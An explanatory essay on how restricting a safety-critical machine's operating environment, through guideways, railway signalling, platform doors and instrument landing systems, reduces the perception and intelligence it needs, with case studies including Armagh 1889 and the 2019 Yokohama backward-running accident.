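# Designing the environment instead of the system: how restricted operating domains reduce the intelligence a safety-critical machine needs

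## The argument and its terms

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as a train, an airliner, a car or a dockside crane. Engineers who automate one can make the machine intelligent enough to handle whatever situations arise, or they can restrict its surroundings so that it has few situations to handle. Most projects combine the two approaches, in very different proportions, and the balance largely determines what kind of control the machine needs.

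A small electric shuttle could run between two stops a kilometre apart on a guideway, a track of its own with a fence on both sides and no crossings. The same vehicle, with the same motor and brakes, could instead drive along a city street.

| Task | Fenced guideway | City street |
|---|---|---|
| Find its own position | Distance along the track, from a wheel counter and fixed markers | Place in the lane, relative to kerbs, parked cars and this week's roadworks |
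| Detect what is ahead | Another shuttle, or nothing | Pedestrians, cyclists, cars, dogs, fallen loads, and things nobody thought of |
| Predict what others will do | Almost nothing, since one controller runs all the shuttles | Whether the man at the kerb is about to step out |
| Read signals | Permission to enter the next section, sent by cable | Traffic lights, road signs, sirens, a police officer's raised hand |
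| Decide | Go, slow down, stop, open the doors | All of that, and when to yield, overtake, swerve or wait behind a delivery van |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give almost the same example in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They write that a shuttle bus could have a dedicated, isolated track instead of sharing its route with vehicles and pedestrians, and would then not need sophisticated AI-based perception.

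Perception means turning sensor data into a description of the surroundings that a controller can use. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, of which perception covers the first two stages. In the paper's example, a barometer senses air pressure and software derives the altitude from it, correcting for the weather. On a guideway, this step is very simple because the software can calculate the distance travelled by multiplying the number of wheel turns by the wheel's circumference. On a street, it is much harder because the software must work out from millions of brightness values in a camera image that, for example, a child is two metres from the kerb and walking towards the vehicle.

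For that job, developers use machine learning, which produces a program's behaviour from example data instead of written rules. Bloomfield and Rushby note that without it, a self-driving car can construct only crude interpretations of the world. The drawback is that nobody writes down what the program should do in each case. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the program does well on the examples, and developers hope it will also do well on similar ones.

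### Why remove an interaction

The argument for restricting a machine's operating domain starts from the fact that safety depends on both the machine and its surroundings. McDermid and colleagues point out that the same humanoid robot could work in a factory or look after people in a retirement home, and that its hazards would differ in each.

An interaction here means any way that something outside the system can affect what the system must do to stay safe. A pedestrian who can walk in front of the shuttle creates one, and so does ice on the track. Removing an interaction also removes every hazard that depends on it. If pedestrians cannot reach the guideway, the shuttle's ability to recognize them no longer affects their safety.

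Engineers distinguish this from mitigation. Bloomfield and Rushby use fire as their illustration: a designer can eliminate the hazard by taking away fuel and sources of ignition, or mitigate it with a fire suppression system, which may itself fail and so brings hazards of its own. Learned perception in a street is mitigation of this sort. (A fence isn't free of new hazards either. Passengers may have to get out past it in an emergency.)

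Restricting the environment may leave a task simple enough for engineers to specify and check completely. It does not always do so, since a fence around an oil refinery keeps the public out but leaves the refinery as complicated as before. The argument works for machines whose difficulty comes mostly from their surroundings, most obviously vehicles.

Complete checking matters because testing alone can't provide enough confidence in these systems. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failure, it has about an even chance of running as long again without failure. Airliners may have a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that even a thousand copies running in parallel would need more than a century.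 Manufacturers get around this by examining the design until they have good reason to think it contains few faults or none. With 95% confidence in the design, a failure-free run supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long as the run.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an examination infeasible for most learned components, because nobody understands in enough detail how they work inside. They describe their position as one end of a spectrum. Other researchers seek assurance for the learned parts directly, through careful training, analysis and testing, and Bloomfield and Rushby grant that both approaches have merit. The dispute doesn't arise for a machine if a fence makes learned perception unnecessary.

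Engineers check safety through hazard analysis and a safety case. Hazard analysis is the systematic search, before use, for the ways a system could lead to harm. One established method goes through the system's outputs with a list of guidewords and asks what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. For the guideway shuttle, engineers would examine the signal that reports closed doors, then the brake command, then the permission to enter the next section. The safety case comes afterwards. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The shuttle's case might rest on two claims. One is that nobody can get onto the track, supported by fence inspections. The other is that the shuttle always stops short of an occupied section, supported by brake tests and an analysis of the control logic. If the shuttle moved to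 the street, the first claim would no longer hold. It would have to be replaced by something like "the shuttle detects every person in time", which is much harder to support with evidence.

### Assumptions, specification and requirement

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, has a compact way to write this down. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, separate three kinds of statement. The requirement R describes what people want to be true in the world, such as "the shuttle never strikes anyone". The specification S describes how the machine behaves at its boundary, using only things it can sense or control. The environment assumptions W are statements about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does, and on which safety depends. (Jackson and Zave write E for these; W, for "world", is a common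 alternative.) The designers' task is to find an S such that

W and S together imply R.

Jackson and Zave work this through for a turnstile at a zoo. The main requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The controller receives a signal for every coin and every push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier, but it gets no signal when a visitor walks in, which is the event the requirement limits. The controller can still meet the requirement by keeping pushes from exceeding coins, because the turnstile makes pushes and entries strictly alternate and prevents anyone from pushing a locked barrier.

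The turnstile has a hydraulic damper, which guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least another 10 pass before the next push. The specification can therefore allow the controller up to 760 milliseconds to lock the turnstile after the last paid-for visitor pushes. Jackson and Zave recommend using this time, since another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary. The damper makes the software's job easier, because without it the controller would have to lock before the next visitor could push, however fast that visitor was.

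A stronger W permits a weaker S. For a given W, the least demanding specification that could suffice is "if W holds, then R holds". Strengthening W means adding facts that rule out more of what could happen. Any machine that was good enough before is still good enough, and some others become good enough. At the extreme, W alone implies R and the machine needs no safety function, as with a shuttle on an uninhabited island.

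The guideway provides a stronger W in this sense. "No person is on the track between stops" is an environment assumption. The fence is a domain constraint, meaning a physical barrier, rule or limit that makes such an assumption true.

None of this is guaranteed when W is false. Suppose the damper leaks and successive pushes can come 300 milliseconds apart. A controller that locks after 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, but somebody can walk in without paying. The proof remains valid, but one of its premises no longer describes the turnstile. *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), puts a 1993 aviation case, Lufthansa Flight 2904, into the same form. The requirement is that reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after touchdown, should be available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The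 specification makes it available exactly when a sensor detects pulses from the wheels. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only if the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway and the sensor registers this. Standing water can make the assumption about the wheels false, because a tyre can skim across it at landing speed while hardly turning. The software would then follow its specification and withhold reverse thrust when the pilots needed it.

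Bloomfield and Rushby think that identifying and stating the assumptions about the environment, W, is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the engineering effort. A design that relies on a stronger W depends more on getting those assumptions right. Engineers still have to do this work if they build a fence, but an inspector can then check some of the assumptions by walking along the fence and looking at it.

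### Counting the cases

A small example shows how fast the task shrinks. Suppose the correct action for the street shuttle depends on ten independent yes/no conditions. Six concern the street: a pedestrian in the path, a cyclist alongside, a car crossing, a parked van in the lane, a red light, an ambulance behind. Four concern the shuttle service itself: another shuttle in the next section, an open door, a wet surface, an occupied stop. Together they give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the shuttle runs on the guideway instead, the design removes the six street conditions, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 combinations. An engineer can list all 16 on one sheet of paper with the correct action beside each, and ask a colleague to check them all.

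Real conditions are rarely yes/no. A pedestrian has a position, a speed and a direction, so 1,024 combinations is far too low a count for the street. Missing a condition entirely is a more serious problem. If a mattress can fall off a lorry, and this wasn't among the ten conditions listed, the true number of combinations is 2,048. A team that has checked every row of its table has then covered half of them, and can't discover this from the table.

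A barrier blocks a route, so it stops whatever would have come that way, including hazards that nobody listed. The arithmetic doesn't account for this advantage. The fence and the absence of crossings keep out the mattress and the stray dog, even though no designer thought of either. They don't stop snow or a maintenance worker with a key to the gate.

A closed environment has few possible interactions, all of them known, and domain constraints keep it that way. In an open environment, nobody can list all the possible interactions when designing the system. McDermid and colleagues write that for many autonomous systems, one can realistically identify hazards only scenario by scenario, and then has to worry whether there are enough scenarios.

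### Choosing a place, altering it, or limiting the machine

In practice, "restricting the domain" can mean three different things, though people often speak of it as one, and each gives different people different duties. Jackson and Zave draw part of this distinction. Their paper treats the environment as fixed and requires the machine to fully accommodate it, while other researchers of the time designed the environment along with the machine. Jackson and Zave regard both approaches as legitimate.

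A developer can choose an easy place for the system to operate and leave that place as it is. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that self-driving is easier on freeways or in traffic jams than on city streets. An automated system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which it is designed to work. Choosing an easy domain requires little construction, but the system must then reliably detect whether it is still inside that domain, which is also a perception task. McDermid and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a system always stays within its ODD.

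Altering a place, by building a fence, closing a crossing or banning traffic, makes W true where it was false before. It costs money, takes space away from other users, and somebody has to maintain the changes for as long as the machine runs. Altering a place is easily confused with choosing one. A company that sends its cars to a freeway is choosing a place, but the freeway is easy for the cars because road builders had already altered it by separating the carriageways and keeping pedestrians out.

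The remaining option is to limit the machine itself. Suppose a shuttle needs half a second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It stops in about 39 metres from 50 km/h and about 5 metres from 15 km/h. The street and the people in it are the same, so W hasn't changed. The specification has gained a speed limit, which is trivial to check, and the sensors now have to be reliable over 5 metres instead of 39. The shuttle still can't stop for a person who steps out one metre ahead, and a very slow vehicle on a fast road creates a hazard for the drivers behind it. Confinement is another limit of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft flown by machine learning and monitored by a conventional navigation system. If the aircraft strays outside its permitted airspace, a conventional guidance system takes over. The learned part can then be completely opaque,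 provided that any behaviour inside that airspace is harmless, which is again an assumption about the world.

### A railway and a road

McDermid and colleagues open their article by contrasting closed and open environments. They write that autonomous systems are nothing new, and give the example of the Docklands Light Railway in London, a forerunner of today's driverless metros. Physical controls keep people off its tracks, and a signalling system governs the movement of the trains. They say such systems have been introduced successfully and have good safety records. They contrast the railway with self-driving cars and with factory robots that work alongside people. These operate in complex, changing and only partly observable environments, and pursue objectives that their designers can state only in part.

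People can give each other incomplete objectives. Someone who asks a friend to drive from York to London doesn't add instructions for a loose horse on the slip road, because the friend will fill in the details on the way. Developers of an automated car have to settle such details beforehand or leave them to the training data. McDermid and colleagues consider the most fundamental challenge to be that a machine makes decisions without a human's understanding of context. They consider machine learning a secondary challenge, though a very important one.

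They give no accident figures for the railway, so the contrast is an explanation they find plausible, not a measurement. The car also differs from the train in two ways, since its surroundings are more open and its job is vaguer. These differences are hard to separate because much of what is vague about driving concerns other people, such as how long to wait for someone who may or may not want to cross, and that question doesn't arise on a track with nobody on it.

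## Trains on closed track, from block signals to driverless metros

The Docklands trains can run without drivers largely because signal engineers spent more than a century reducing what a driver has to judge. Most of those engineers wanted to prevent collisions and had no interest in automation. Collisions are hard to prevent because a train can't swerve and often needs more room to stop than its driver can see.

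Early railways kept trains apart mainly by time. Station staff waited some minutes after one train left before sending the next, a practice called time-interval working. If a train broke down between stations, its guard had to run back along the line to warn the driver of the next one. Staff had to assume that the train ahead had kept moving, because they could not check from the station.

### One train to a section

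Block working replaces that assumption with one that staff can check. The railway divides its line into sections, called blocks, and allows only one train at a time into each. The electric telegraph made this practical from the 1840s by letting signalmen several miles apart exchange messages about trains. Suppose a train is waiting at signal box A to travel to signal box B.

1. The signalman at A asks B by telegraph whether the section is clear.
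2. The signalman at B accepts the train if the previous one has passed him complete, with the lamp still on its last vehicle. A missing lamp would mean that some carriages might still be standing in the section.
3. The signalman at A clears his signal, the train enters, and he returns the signal to danger behind it.
4. The signalman at B watches the train go by, looks for the lamp, and tells A that the section is clear.

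If the train breaks down halfway, B never sends the last message, so A holds the next train, and neither man needs to know what went wrong.

Junctions need a further safeguard because a signalman could clear a signal while the points (the movable rails that send a train one way or the other) were set the wrong way. Where two lines merge into one, there is one set of points and a signal on each approach. The points and both signals have two positions each, which makes eight combinations. Four are safe: both signals at danger with the points set either way, or one signal clear with the points set for its line and the other signal at danger. In a mechanical interlocking, notched bars connect the levers so that a lever can move only when the others are in the right positions. This prevents the signalman from setting any of the four dangerous combinations, even deliberately. Relays, and then computers,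 later replaced the bars. A large station has far too many combinations to list, but the rules that determine which are safe are short, and engineers can check a layout against them because they installed every signal and set of points.

### Armagh, 1889

The single-track line between Newry and Armagh in Ireland had no block working. A driver could enter a stretch of it only with a staff or ticket for that stretch. This kept trains from meeting head-on, but one train could still follow another with only an interval of time between them.

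On 12 June 1889 a heavy excursion train, carrying mostly Sunday school children, stalled about 200 metres short of the top of a long climb out of Armagh. The regular passenger train had set off about 20 minutes behind it. The Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, by the government investigator Major-General Hutchinson, records that the railway official in charge decided to split the train and take the front part on first. All 15 vehicles had a vacuum brake, but it worked only while the pipe along the train was intact, so uncoupling the train left the rear portion without it. Only a hand brake and some stones behind the wheels then held the ten rear vehicles on a gradient of 1 in 75.

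When the driver reversed slightly to get his engine started, he bumped them. They crushed the stones and ran downhill for a mile and a half, probably reaching about 40 miles an hour, and struck the regular train, whose driver had almost stopped it. By the time Hutchinson signed his report on 8 July, 78 people had died.

Hutchinson thought that an automatic brake, which goes on by itself when the pipe parts, would almost certainly have prevented the Armagh collision. He thought block working would only have made it less deadly. Block working keeps a second train from entering an occupied section but doesn't stop the first from rolling back out. Under it, the regular train would have been standing at Armagh platform, and the runaway carriages would have lost some speed on the level before they reached it, or would have run into a goods yard.

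Hutchinson also repeated the manoeuvre with a similar train. The hand brake held all ten vehicles when the engine bumped them, even without stones behind the rear wheels. He concluded that on the day either the guard hadn't applied it properly or a passenger had meddled with the handle. So the equipment was adequate as long as everybody did the right thing, whereas an automatic brake doesn't depend on that.

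Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act the same year. *A runaway disaster*, in *The Irish Times*, describes the Act as rushed. Section 1, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, allowed the Board of Trade to order any railway company to adopt block working on its passenger lines, interlock its points and signals, and fit continuous brakes to its passenger trains. The brake had to be "self-applying in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action".

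The Board had already required block working on new lines for years, but the Newry and Armagh line dated from 1864, so the rule did not apply to it. In Hansard's *HC Deb 15 July 1889 vol 338 cc392-3*, one MP asked whether the company used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles. Another question, in Hansard's *HC Deb 18 June 1889 vol 337 cc118-9*, referred to inspectors who had recommended automatic brakes in reports on many hundreds of accidents since 1877.

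### Making a failure look like a train

The automatic brake is what signal engineers call fail-safe, meaning that if a part fails, the equipment should stop trains. They apply this principle almost everywhere. The track circuit, which detects trains without a signalman watching for a lamp, is probably the neatest example.

A battery at one end of a section of track sends a small current along one rail, through a relay at the other end, and back along the other rail. As long as current flows through the relay, it stays up and allows the signal to show clear. When a train enters, its steel wheels and axles connect the two rails and give the current a shorter path back to the battery. The relay loses its current and drops, and the signal goes to danger.

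If the battery dies, a wire comes loose or a rail breaks through, the relay drops as well. The circuit can't distinguish these faults from a train, and it doesn't need to, because the right response to all of them is to hold the next train. However, rust or crushed leaves can insulate the wheels from the rails and hide a train, so engineers still have to analyse the few ways a fail-safe device can fail.

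Rubber-tyred trains don't connect the rails electrically, so they need another method of detection. On Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021), an antenna at the front of the train sends a check-in signal to a wire loop in each section it enters. When the train has left the section, the loop in the next one picks up a check-out signal from an antenna at the rear.

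### Clear line, permitted speed

Once equipment establishes which sections are empty, a controller on the train needs two pieces of information to avoid hitting another train. It needs to know how far ahead the line is clear and what speed the track allows. The rest is arithmetic. A train that travels at speed v and slows at a constant rate a stops in a distance of

v² / 2a.

A train travelling at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, and braking at 1 metre per second squared stops in 22.2² / 2, or about 247 metres. At 40 km/h it stops in about 62 metres.

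Engineers then allow for worse braking. If the brakes take two seconds to respond, the train covers another 44 metres before it begins to slow. If wet rails cut the deceleration to 0.7 m/s², the braking distance grows from 247 to 353 metres. Designers choose the worst values they consider credible, add a margin and space the trains accordingly. They can measure every quantity in the calculation on a test track, and nobody has to judge what lies ahead. They do assume that the train in front won't run backwards, as the one at Armagh did.

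A machine can do this calculation at least as well as a driver. On the Seaside Line, loops in the track transmit the permitted speed to the train. An onboard unit compares that limit with the speed of the wheels and brakes the train if it is going too fast.

Railway engineers call this function automatic train protection and keep it separate from automatic train operation, which drives the train. Peleska and co-authors adopt this separation in their study of how autonomous trains might be certified. Protection has to meet the highest railway safety integrity level, and these levels set how rigorously engineers must develop and check a function. The driving software can meet a lower one because the protection equipment stops the train if the driving goes wrong. A fault that makes the train accelerate too hard is a nuisance rather than a danger, so long as the two systems don't share a weakness.

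### Taking the driver off the train

London's Post Office Railway carried mail in small driverless trains through its own tunnels. It had no passengers, and only its staff had reason to be near the track. Operators automated passenger trains more gradually. On London's Victoria line, which opened in 1968, automatic equipment drove the trains between stations, but a driver stayed in the cab to close the doors, press the start buttons and watch the line.

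Airports could automate further because their lines were short and new. The American company Westinghouse first tried to sell Pittsburgh a rubber-tyred vehicle on an elevated concrete track, nicknamed Skybus, but local politicians opposed it and the city never built the line. According to RailTech's *Airports outpace railways in implementing ATO*, Westinghouse then built Tampa International Airport a system that opened in 1971 with eight vehicles. More than 50 airports worldwide now have such people movers, mostly on dedicated elevated routes of up to about five kilometres.

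Cities followed in the early 1980s. Fraunhofer's *Safe and driverless public transport* calls the VAL system in Lille, northern France, which opened in 1983, the world's first driverless metro. Meeting papers from Japan's transport ministry, MLIT's *無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会* (2019), list Kobe's Port Island line as running without staff even earlier, from August 1982, though with small guideway vehicles that many people wouldn't call a metro. The Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987 without drivers but with a member of staff on each train.

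Railways sort these arrangements into Grades of Automation (GoA).

| Grade | Who drives between stations | Who looks after doors, obstacles and emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | A driver, with protection equipment that can brake the train | The driver |
| GoA2 | Automatic equipment | A driver in the cab, as on the Victoria line |
| GoA3 | Automatic equipment | An attendant somewhere on the train, as in Docklands |
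| GoA4 | Automatic equipment | Barriers, sensors and control-room staff, with nobody on board |

Moving from GoA1 to GoA2 changes mostly the train and its controls. The step to GoA4 changes the surroundings as well. Peleska and co-authors note that the GoA4 lines already in service run in segregated environments, with protection against people getting onto the track, radio or cable communication along the whole route, precise information about each train's position, and doors along the platform edge. (Lines with level crossings and unfenced track offer much less of this.)

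In a 2018 opinion article in Undark, the computer scientist Jesse Dunietz counted more than 70 fully automated metro lines in 40 cities and wrote that the length of urban track capable of driverless running was doubling every decade. Fraunhofer's later count of more than sixty systems doesn't conflict with his figure, because one system may have several lines.

Dunietz attributes the spread of driverless metros mainly to economics. A few people can supervise many trains, and an operator can run short trains often without paying a driver for each. The saving is much smaller for a long-distance freight train, which already carries some 300 truckloads with only a small crew at a time.

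### What the driver was still doing

When driving is automated, the driver still has duties that seem minor as long as someone is there to perform them. A GoA4 operator runs trains without staff on board, so it has to find another way to perform each one.

| Driver's task | Usual replacement |
|---|---|
| Watch the track for people and objects | Tunnels, viaducts and fences, with alarms where someone could still get in |
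| Watch the platform edge | Platform doors, or sensors that detect a person on the track |
| Close the doors without trapping anyone | Sensors in the doors, and controls that prevent departure while a door is open |
| Notice smoke or fire | Detectors, cameras and passenger alarms, with staff in a control room |
| Evacuate the train | Intercoms, walkways beside the track and staff who travel to the train |
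| Notice that the train is behaving oddly | Automatic checks for the faults that designers foresaw |

Platform doors are the clearest example of removing an interaction, because they keep passengers from falling or jumping in front of an arriving train. They stand along the platform edge and open only when a train is behind them. On the Seaside Line, the platform gates open and close together with the train doors, and station equipment sends the departure command only when both sets are shut.

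The platforms on Nuremberg's U2 and U3 lines have no such doors. The lines have run driverless since 2008 and, according to Fraunhofer, carry more than 200,000 people on an average working day. Cameras and radar monitor the platforms, and if someone falls into the track bed, obstacle detection there triggers the brakes of an approaching train. Separate sensors raise an alarm if anyone walks into the tunnel.

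This is mitigation, which Bloomfield and Rushby contrast with removing a hazard, and it requires a form of perception. That perception is much easier than on a street, because the sensors cover a fixed strip of ground where nothing large should ever be except a train. The train should stop for a child or a suitcase, so the sensors don't have to tell them apart or predict where either will go next.

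Track sensors can't shorten a train's braking distance. A train that enters a station at 50 km/h and slows at 1 metre per second squared needs 96 metres to stop. If somebody falls onto the track 30 metres in front of it, the train will hit them even if the sensors work perfectly. A platform door would have prevented the fall. Sensors can also stop trains for harmless objects, which doors don't do. Their advantage is that they leave the platform edge open, so train doors don't all have to line up with fixed openings.

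Evacuation depends more on people than the other items on the list do. Dunietz quotes Gerard McFadden, engineering director at the English train operator Govia Thameslink Railway, who thinks it is far better to have a staff member on a broken-down train than to leave 1,300 or 1,700 passengers waiting for one to arrive. GoA4 operators accept that wait but try to keep it short, and they still have people monitor the trains. Ashley Nunes, a transport researcher at MIT, told Dunietz that he and his colleagues had found no safety-critical system without real-time human oversight.

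It is hard to establish whether all this makes a line safer than one with drivers. Fraunhofer writes that self-driving trains increase passenger safety because monitoring systems react faster than people, and reports that Nuremberg's operator is very satisfied, but it gives no accident rates. Accident rates alone would not show whether removing the driver made a line safer, because automated lines tend to be newer and many have platform doors, which would protect people just as well with a driver in the cab. A fair comparison would need driven and driverless lines with the same barriers, or one line before and after it lost its drivers with nothing else changed.

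### Osaka and Yokohama

Two accidents in Japan show what can still go wrong on a well-protected track. Osaka's New Tram had run without staff for two years when, on 5 October 1993, a train failed to stop at its terminus, Suminoekoen, and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. The line reopened the following month, still driven automatically but with an attendant on every train. The MLIT papers show that the attendants stayed until February 2000.

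The accident in Yokohama is better documented. At 20:15 on 1 June 2019, an unstaffed five-car train on the Kanazawa Seaside Line was due to leave the terminus at Shin-Sugita. It set off backwards, reached 25 km/h and hit the buffer stop at the end of the track about eight seconds later. Of the 25 passengers, 17 were hurt, 12 of them seriously. Control-room staff learned of the accident from the emergency-brake indication on their screens and from a passenger who used the alarm button.

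The Japan Transport Safety Board traced the cause to a broken wire. Two wires running the length of the train control which way the motors turn. The motors drive the train away from Shin-Sugita when the F wire is live, and towards it when the R wire is live. The F wire had rubbed against a steel frame as the train vibrated, until its insulation wore through and the wire broke.

The wire broke during the previous outbound trip, but the train kept going because its motor controllers kept the last direction they had received. The return trip used the R wire, which was intact, and no alarm had reported the break when the train stood at Shin-Sugita. When the R wire went dead for the next departure, both wires were dead. The motor controllers again kept the last direction, which was now towards the buffers.

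The MLIT papers describe how the seven operators of such lines in Japan handled the four possible states of these wires. Six of the seven handled them the same way.

| F wire | R wire | Yokohama's motors | The other six operators' motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Dead | Drive forwards | Drive forwards |
| Dead | Live | Drive backwards | Drive backwards |
| Live | Live | Don't drive | Don't drive |
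| Dead | Dead | Keep the last direction | Don't drive |

At the other six, a broken wire would have left a train stopped in the station. The Yokohama designers had departed from the principle behind the track circuit and the automatic brake, that a loss of current or pressure stops the train.

Several other functions might have caught the error. The station equipment received confirmation that the train had switched to the outbound direction, but the confirmation came from a different wire, which selects the leading cab. The designers had first planned to take it from the F and R wires. They changed this during the design reviews, because the two readings would have disagreed whenever a train backed up slightly to correct its stopping position.

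The train also had a function to detect backward running. It was designed for trains that slip back a little when starting on a slope, and it compared the rotation of the wheels with the direction on the F or R wire. The broken wire that sent the train the wrong way also disabled this function, because both wires were dead and there was no direction to compare with the rotation. Had the function worked, it would have triggered after one second above 3 km/h, a point the train would have reached within about two metres at the recorded acceleration.

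Speed protection was working, but the train never exceeded the permitted speed of 40 km/h. A zone with a stricter limit, meant for trains that overrun the platform, lay behind the train. That limit would have applied only after the train had moved back 24,586 millimetres, when the antenna on the first car crossed into the zone. The buffer stop was 24,500 millimetres behind the last car, so the train hit it 86 millimetres before the stricter limit would have applied.

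Closing off the track made no difference here, because nobody had strayed onto the line, nothing blocked it, and no other train was close. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the environment assumptions all held and the fault lay in the machine. Exclusion protects the train and people outside it from each other. It does little for passengers if the train itself malfunctions, and the train can still run into the end of the line.

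This case counts against the argument that engineers can check a simple system completely. Two wires have four possible states, and the motor controller's specification listed all four, including the one that led to the accident. But nobody had written down what should happen if a command to move arrived while both wires were dead. The line's operator and the train's manufacturer held 32 design reviews between December 2008 and June 2010, and another 31 meetings included the equipment makers, but none of them examined that situation.

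The Board found that the parts had good records individually. The direction circuit followed the design of the line's older trains, which had no such memory, and the motor controller came from ordinary railways, where other circuits check the direction before the motors get power. The danger arose only when the designers combined them. The operator believed that the manufacturer was responsible for the design of the whole train, and the manufacturer believed that the equipment makers were responsible for the safety of their own devices. The Board also noted that Japanese builders seldom analysed hazards systematically on trains for domestic railways. They relied on experience with earlier designs, and no unstaffed train had run backwards before.

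A closed environment does not guarantee safety, but it made a complete check feasible, which distinguishes the railway from the street. Nobody did that check before the accident. Afterwards, investigators could find the missing case, compare it with six other designs and specify a fix. MLIT's interim findings, *「無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会」中間とりまとめ* (2019), endorse a change that keeps the train from departing if both wires are dead, and note that other operators already had such measures.

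A driver could plausibly have stopped the train before it hit the buffers. The train gained speed at about 0.9 metres per second squared. If its brakes could slow it at 1 metre per second squared, a driver would have had about five seconds to apply them and still stop in time, which is long enough to notice that the train is moving the wrong way. More generally, the Board expects the crew of a staffed train to detect abnormal behaviour and stop, and says that on an unstaffed train the system as a whole has to detect it.

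A driver's contribution is hard to specify because it includes noticing things that nobody listed. In January 2019, the driver of a guideway train travelling at about 30 km/h in Saitama, north of Tokyo, heard a boom from the rear and braked (Japan Transport Safety Board, 2020). Dunietz mentions New York train crews who report an unusual sparkle ahead or a strange motion over a stretch of track. An engineer can install a microphone, but has to decide in advance which sounds should stop the train.

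Control-room staff can make up for some of this, but only with the information that reaches them. When the 2021 Chiba earthquake derailed an automatically operated guideway train, a dispatcher switched the power back on about ten minutes later, intending to bring the train to a nearby station by remote control. A ground fault caused sparks, and smoke rose from under the floor.

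## Autopilots and automatic landing in protected airspace

Aircraft flew under automatic control half a century before the first driverless metros, although nobody can fence off airspace. When Wiley Post flew alone around the world in 1933, a Sperry autopilot kept his Lockheed Vega level and on course while he navigated or rested, but it could not detect other aircraft or mountains.

### Holding a heading and a height

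An autopilot of this kind works by feedback. It measures how far the aircraft has strayed from the chosen setting and moves the controls to reduce the difference. Its reference is a gyroscope, a spinning wheel mounted so that its axis keeps pointing the same way while the aircraft turns around it.

Suppose a gust tips the aircraft 4 degrees to the left, and the autopilot follows the rule

aileron angle = −0.5 × bank angle.

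The ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft, move 2 degrees in the direction that lifts the left wing. Once the bank has shrunk to 2 degrees the ailerons are at 1 degree, and both reach zero together. A second gyroscope can hold the heading in the same way through the rudder. For height, an autopilot can use a sealed capsule that expands as the air pressure falls, and correct with the elevator. (Real autopilots also need some damping, or the aircraft would overshoot and rock from side to side.)

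The designer of an autopilot has to know how the aircraft responds to its controls, which a test pilot can measure. The autopilot's control rule doesn't depend on other traffic. In the 1930s, when the sky was nearly empty, pilots avoided each other mostly by looking out of the window. As traffic grew, controllers on the ground began to assign routes and levels. If one aircraft holds 11,000 feet and another holds 12,000, they can cross without either detecting the other. The autopilot only has to follow its setting accurately, while the controller and crew make sure that the setting is safe.

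Assigned levels constrain the domain by rule, so they work only if pilots follow them. Airliners now carry collision-avoidance equipment, but it also depends on cooperation. It exchanges radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft, so it can't detect a glider without one.

### Landing on a radio beam

Landing needs far more precision than cruising. A compass heading and a pressure reading won't reliably put an airliner's wheels on a strip 60 metres wide. Engineers installed transmitters beside the runway instead of trying to build a machine that recognizes runways. A British Trident airliner used the transmitters' signals to make the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight in 1965.

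The transmitters form the instrument landing system (ILS), which the German air accident investigation bureau, BFU, describes in its report on a 2011 landing at Munich. A row of antennas beyond the far end of the runway, called the localizer, transmits a radio signal carrying two tones, at 90 and 150 hertz. From an approaching pilot's viewpoint, the 90-hertz tone is stronger to the left of the runway's centreline and the 150-hertz tone is stronger to the right. Near the centreline, the difference in their strength is proportional to the aircraft's angle off course. Another transmitter, the glide slope, provides the same guidance vertically, marking a 3-degree descent at Munich, or about 52 metres for every kilometre flown.

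On a Boeing 777, an automatic landing then goes as follows.

1. The autopilot steers to keep the localizer's two tones equal, and holds the aircraft on the glide slope.
2. At about 50 feet above the runway, the flare begins. The autopilot raises the nose so that the aircraft settles in a shallow curve, and it closes the throttles between 50 and 25 feet. It takes the height from a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground below.
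3. Below 2 feet, the roll-out mode becomes active. After touchdown, the autopilot uses the rudder and the nose wheel to keep following the localizer along the runway.

The autopilot follows a line in a radio field that engineers have aligned with the runway, so the aircraft reaches the runway without the autopilot having to detect it.

The 777 has three autopilot computers and three localizer antennas so that a single broken wire doesn't disrupt the landing. If one channel disagrees with the other two, those two can continue the landing. With only two channels, a disagreement would show that one was faulty but not which one, and the pilots would have to take over.

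Invented but plausible numbers can illustrate what the third channel adds. Suppose one channel fails about once in 10,000 hours, and the landing depends on it for the last 30 seconds. Its chance of failing in that time is about 1 in 1.2 million. The chance that two of the three fail is 3 × (1/1,200,000)², or about 2 in a trillion. This is how designers can meet a limit of one catastrophic failure in about a billion flight hours. But they can multiply the probabilities only if the channels fail independently.

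Regulators decide how low an aircraft may descend while relying on the beams. Pilots who cannot see the runway or its lights at the decision height must climb away. Runway visual range is how far along the runway pilots can see its markings or lights. These are the limits in the German guideline of 1998, as BFU reproduces them.

| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or more | At least 550 m |
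| II | From 100 to just under 200 feet | At least 300 m |
| IIIa | From 50 to just under 100 feet | At least 200 m |
| IIIb | Below 50 feet, or none | From 75 to just under 200 m |
| IIIc | None | No minimum |

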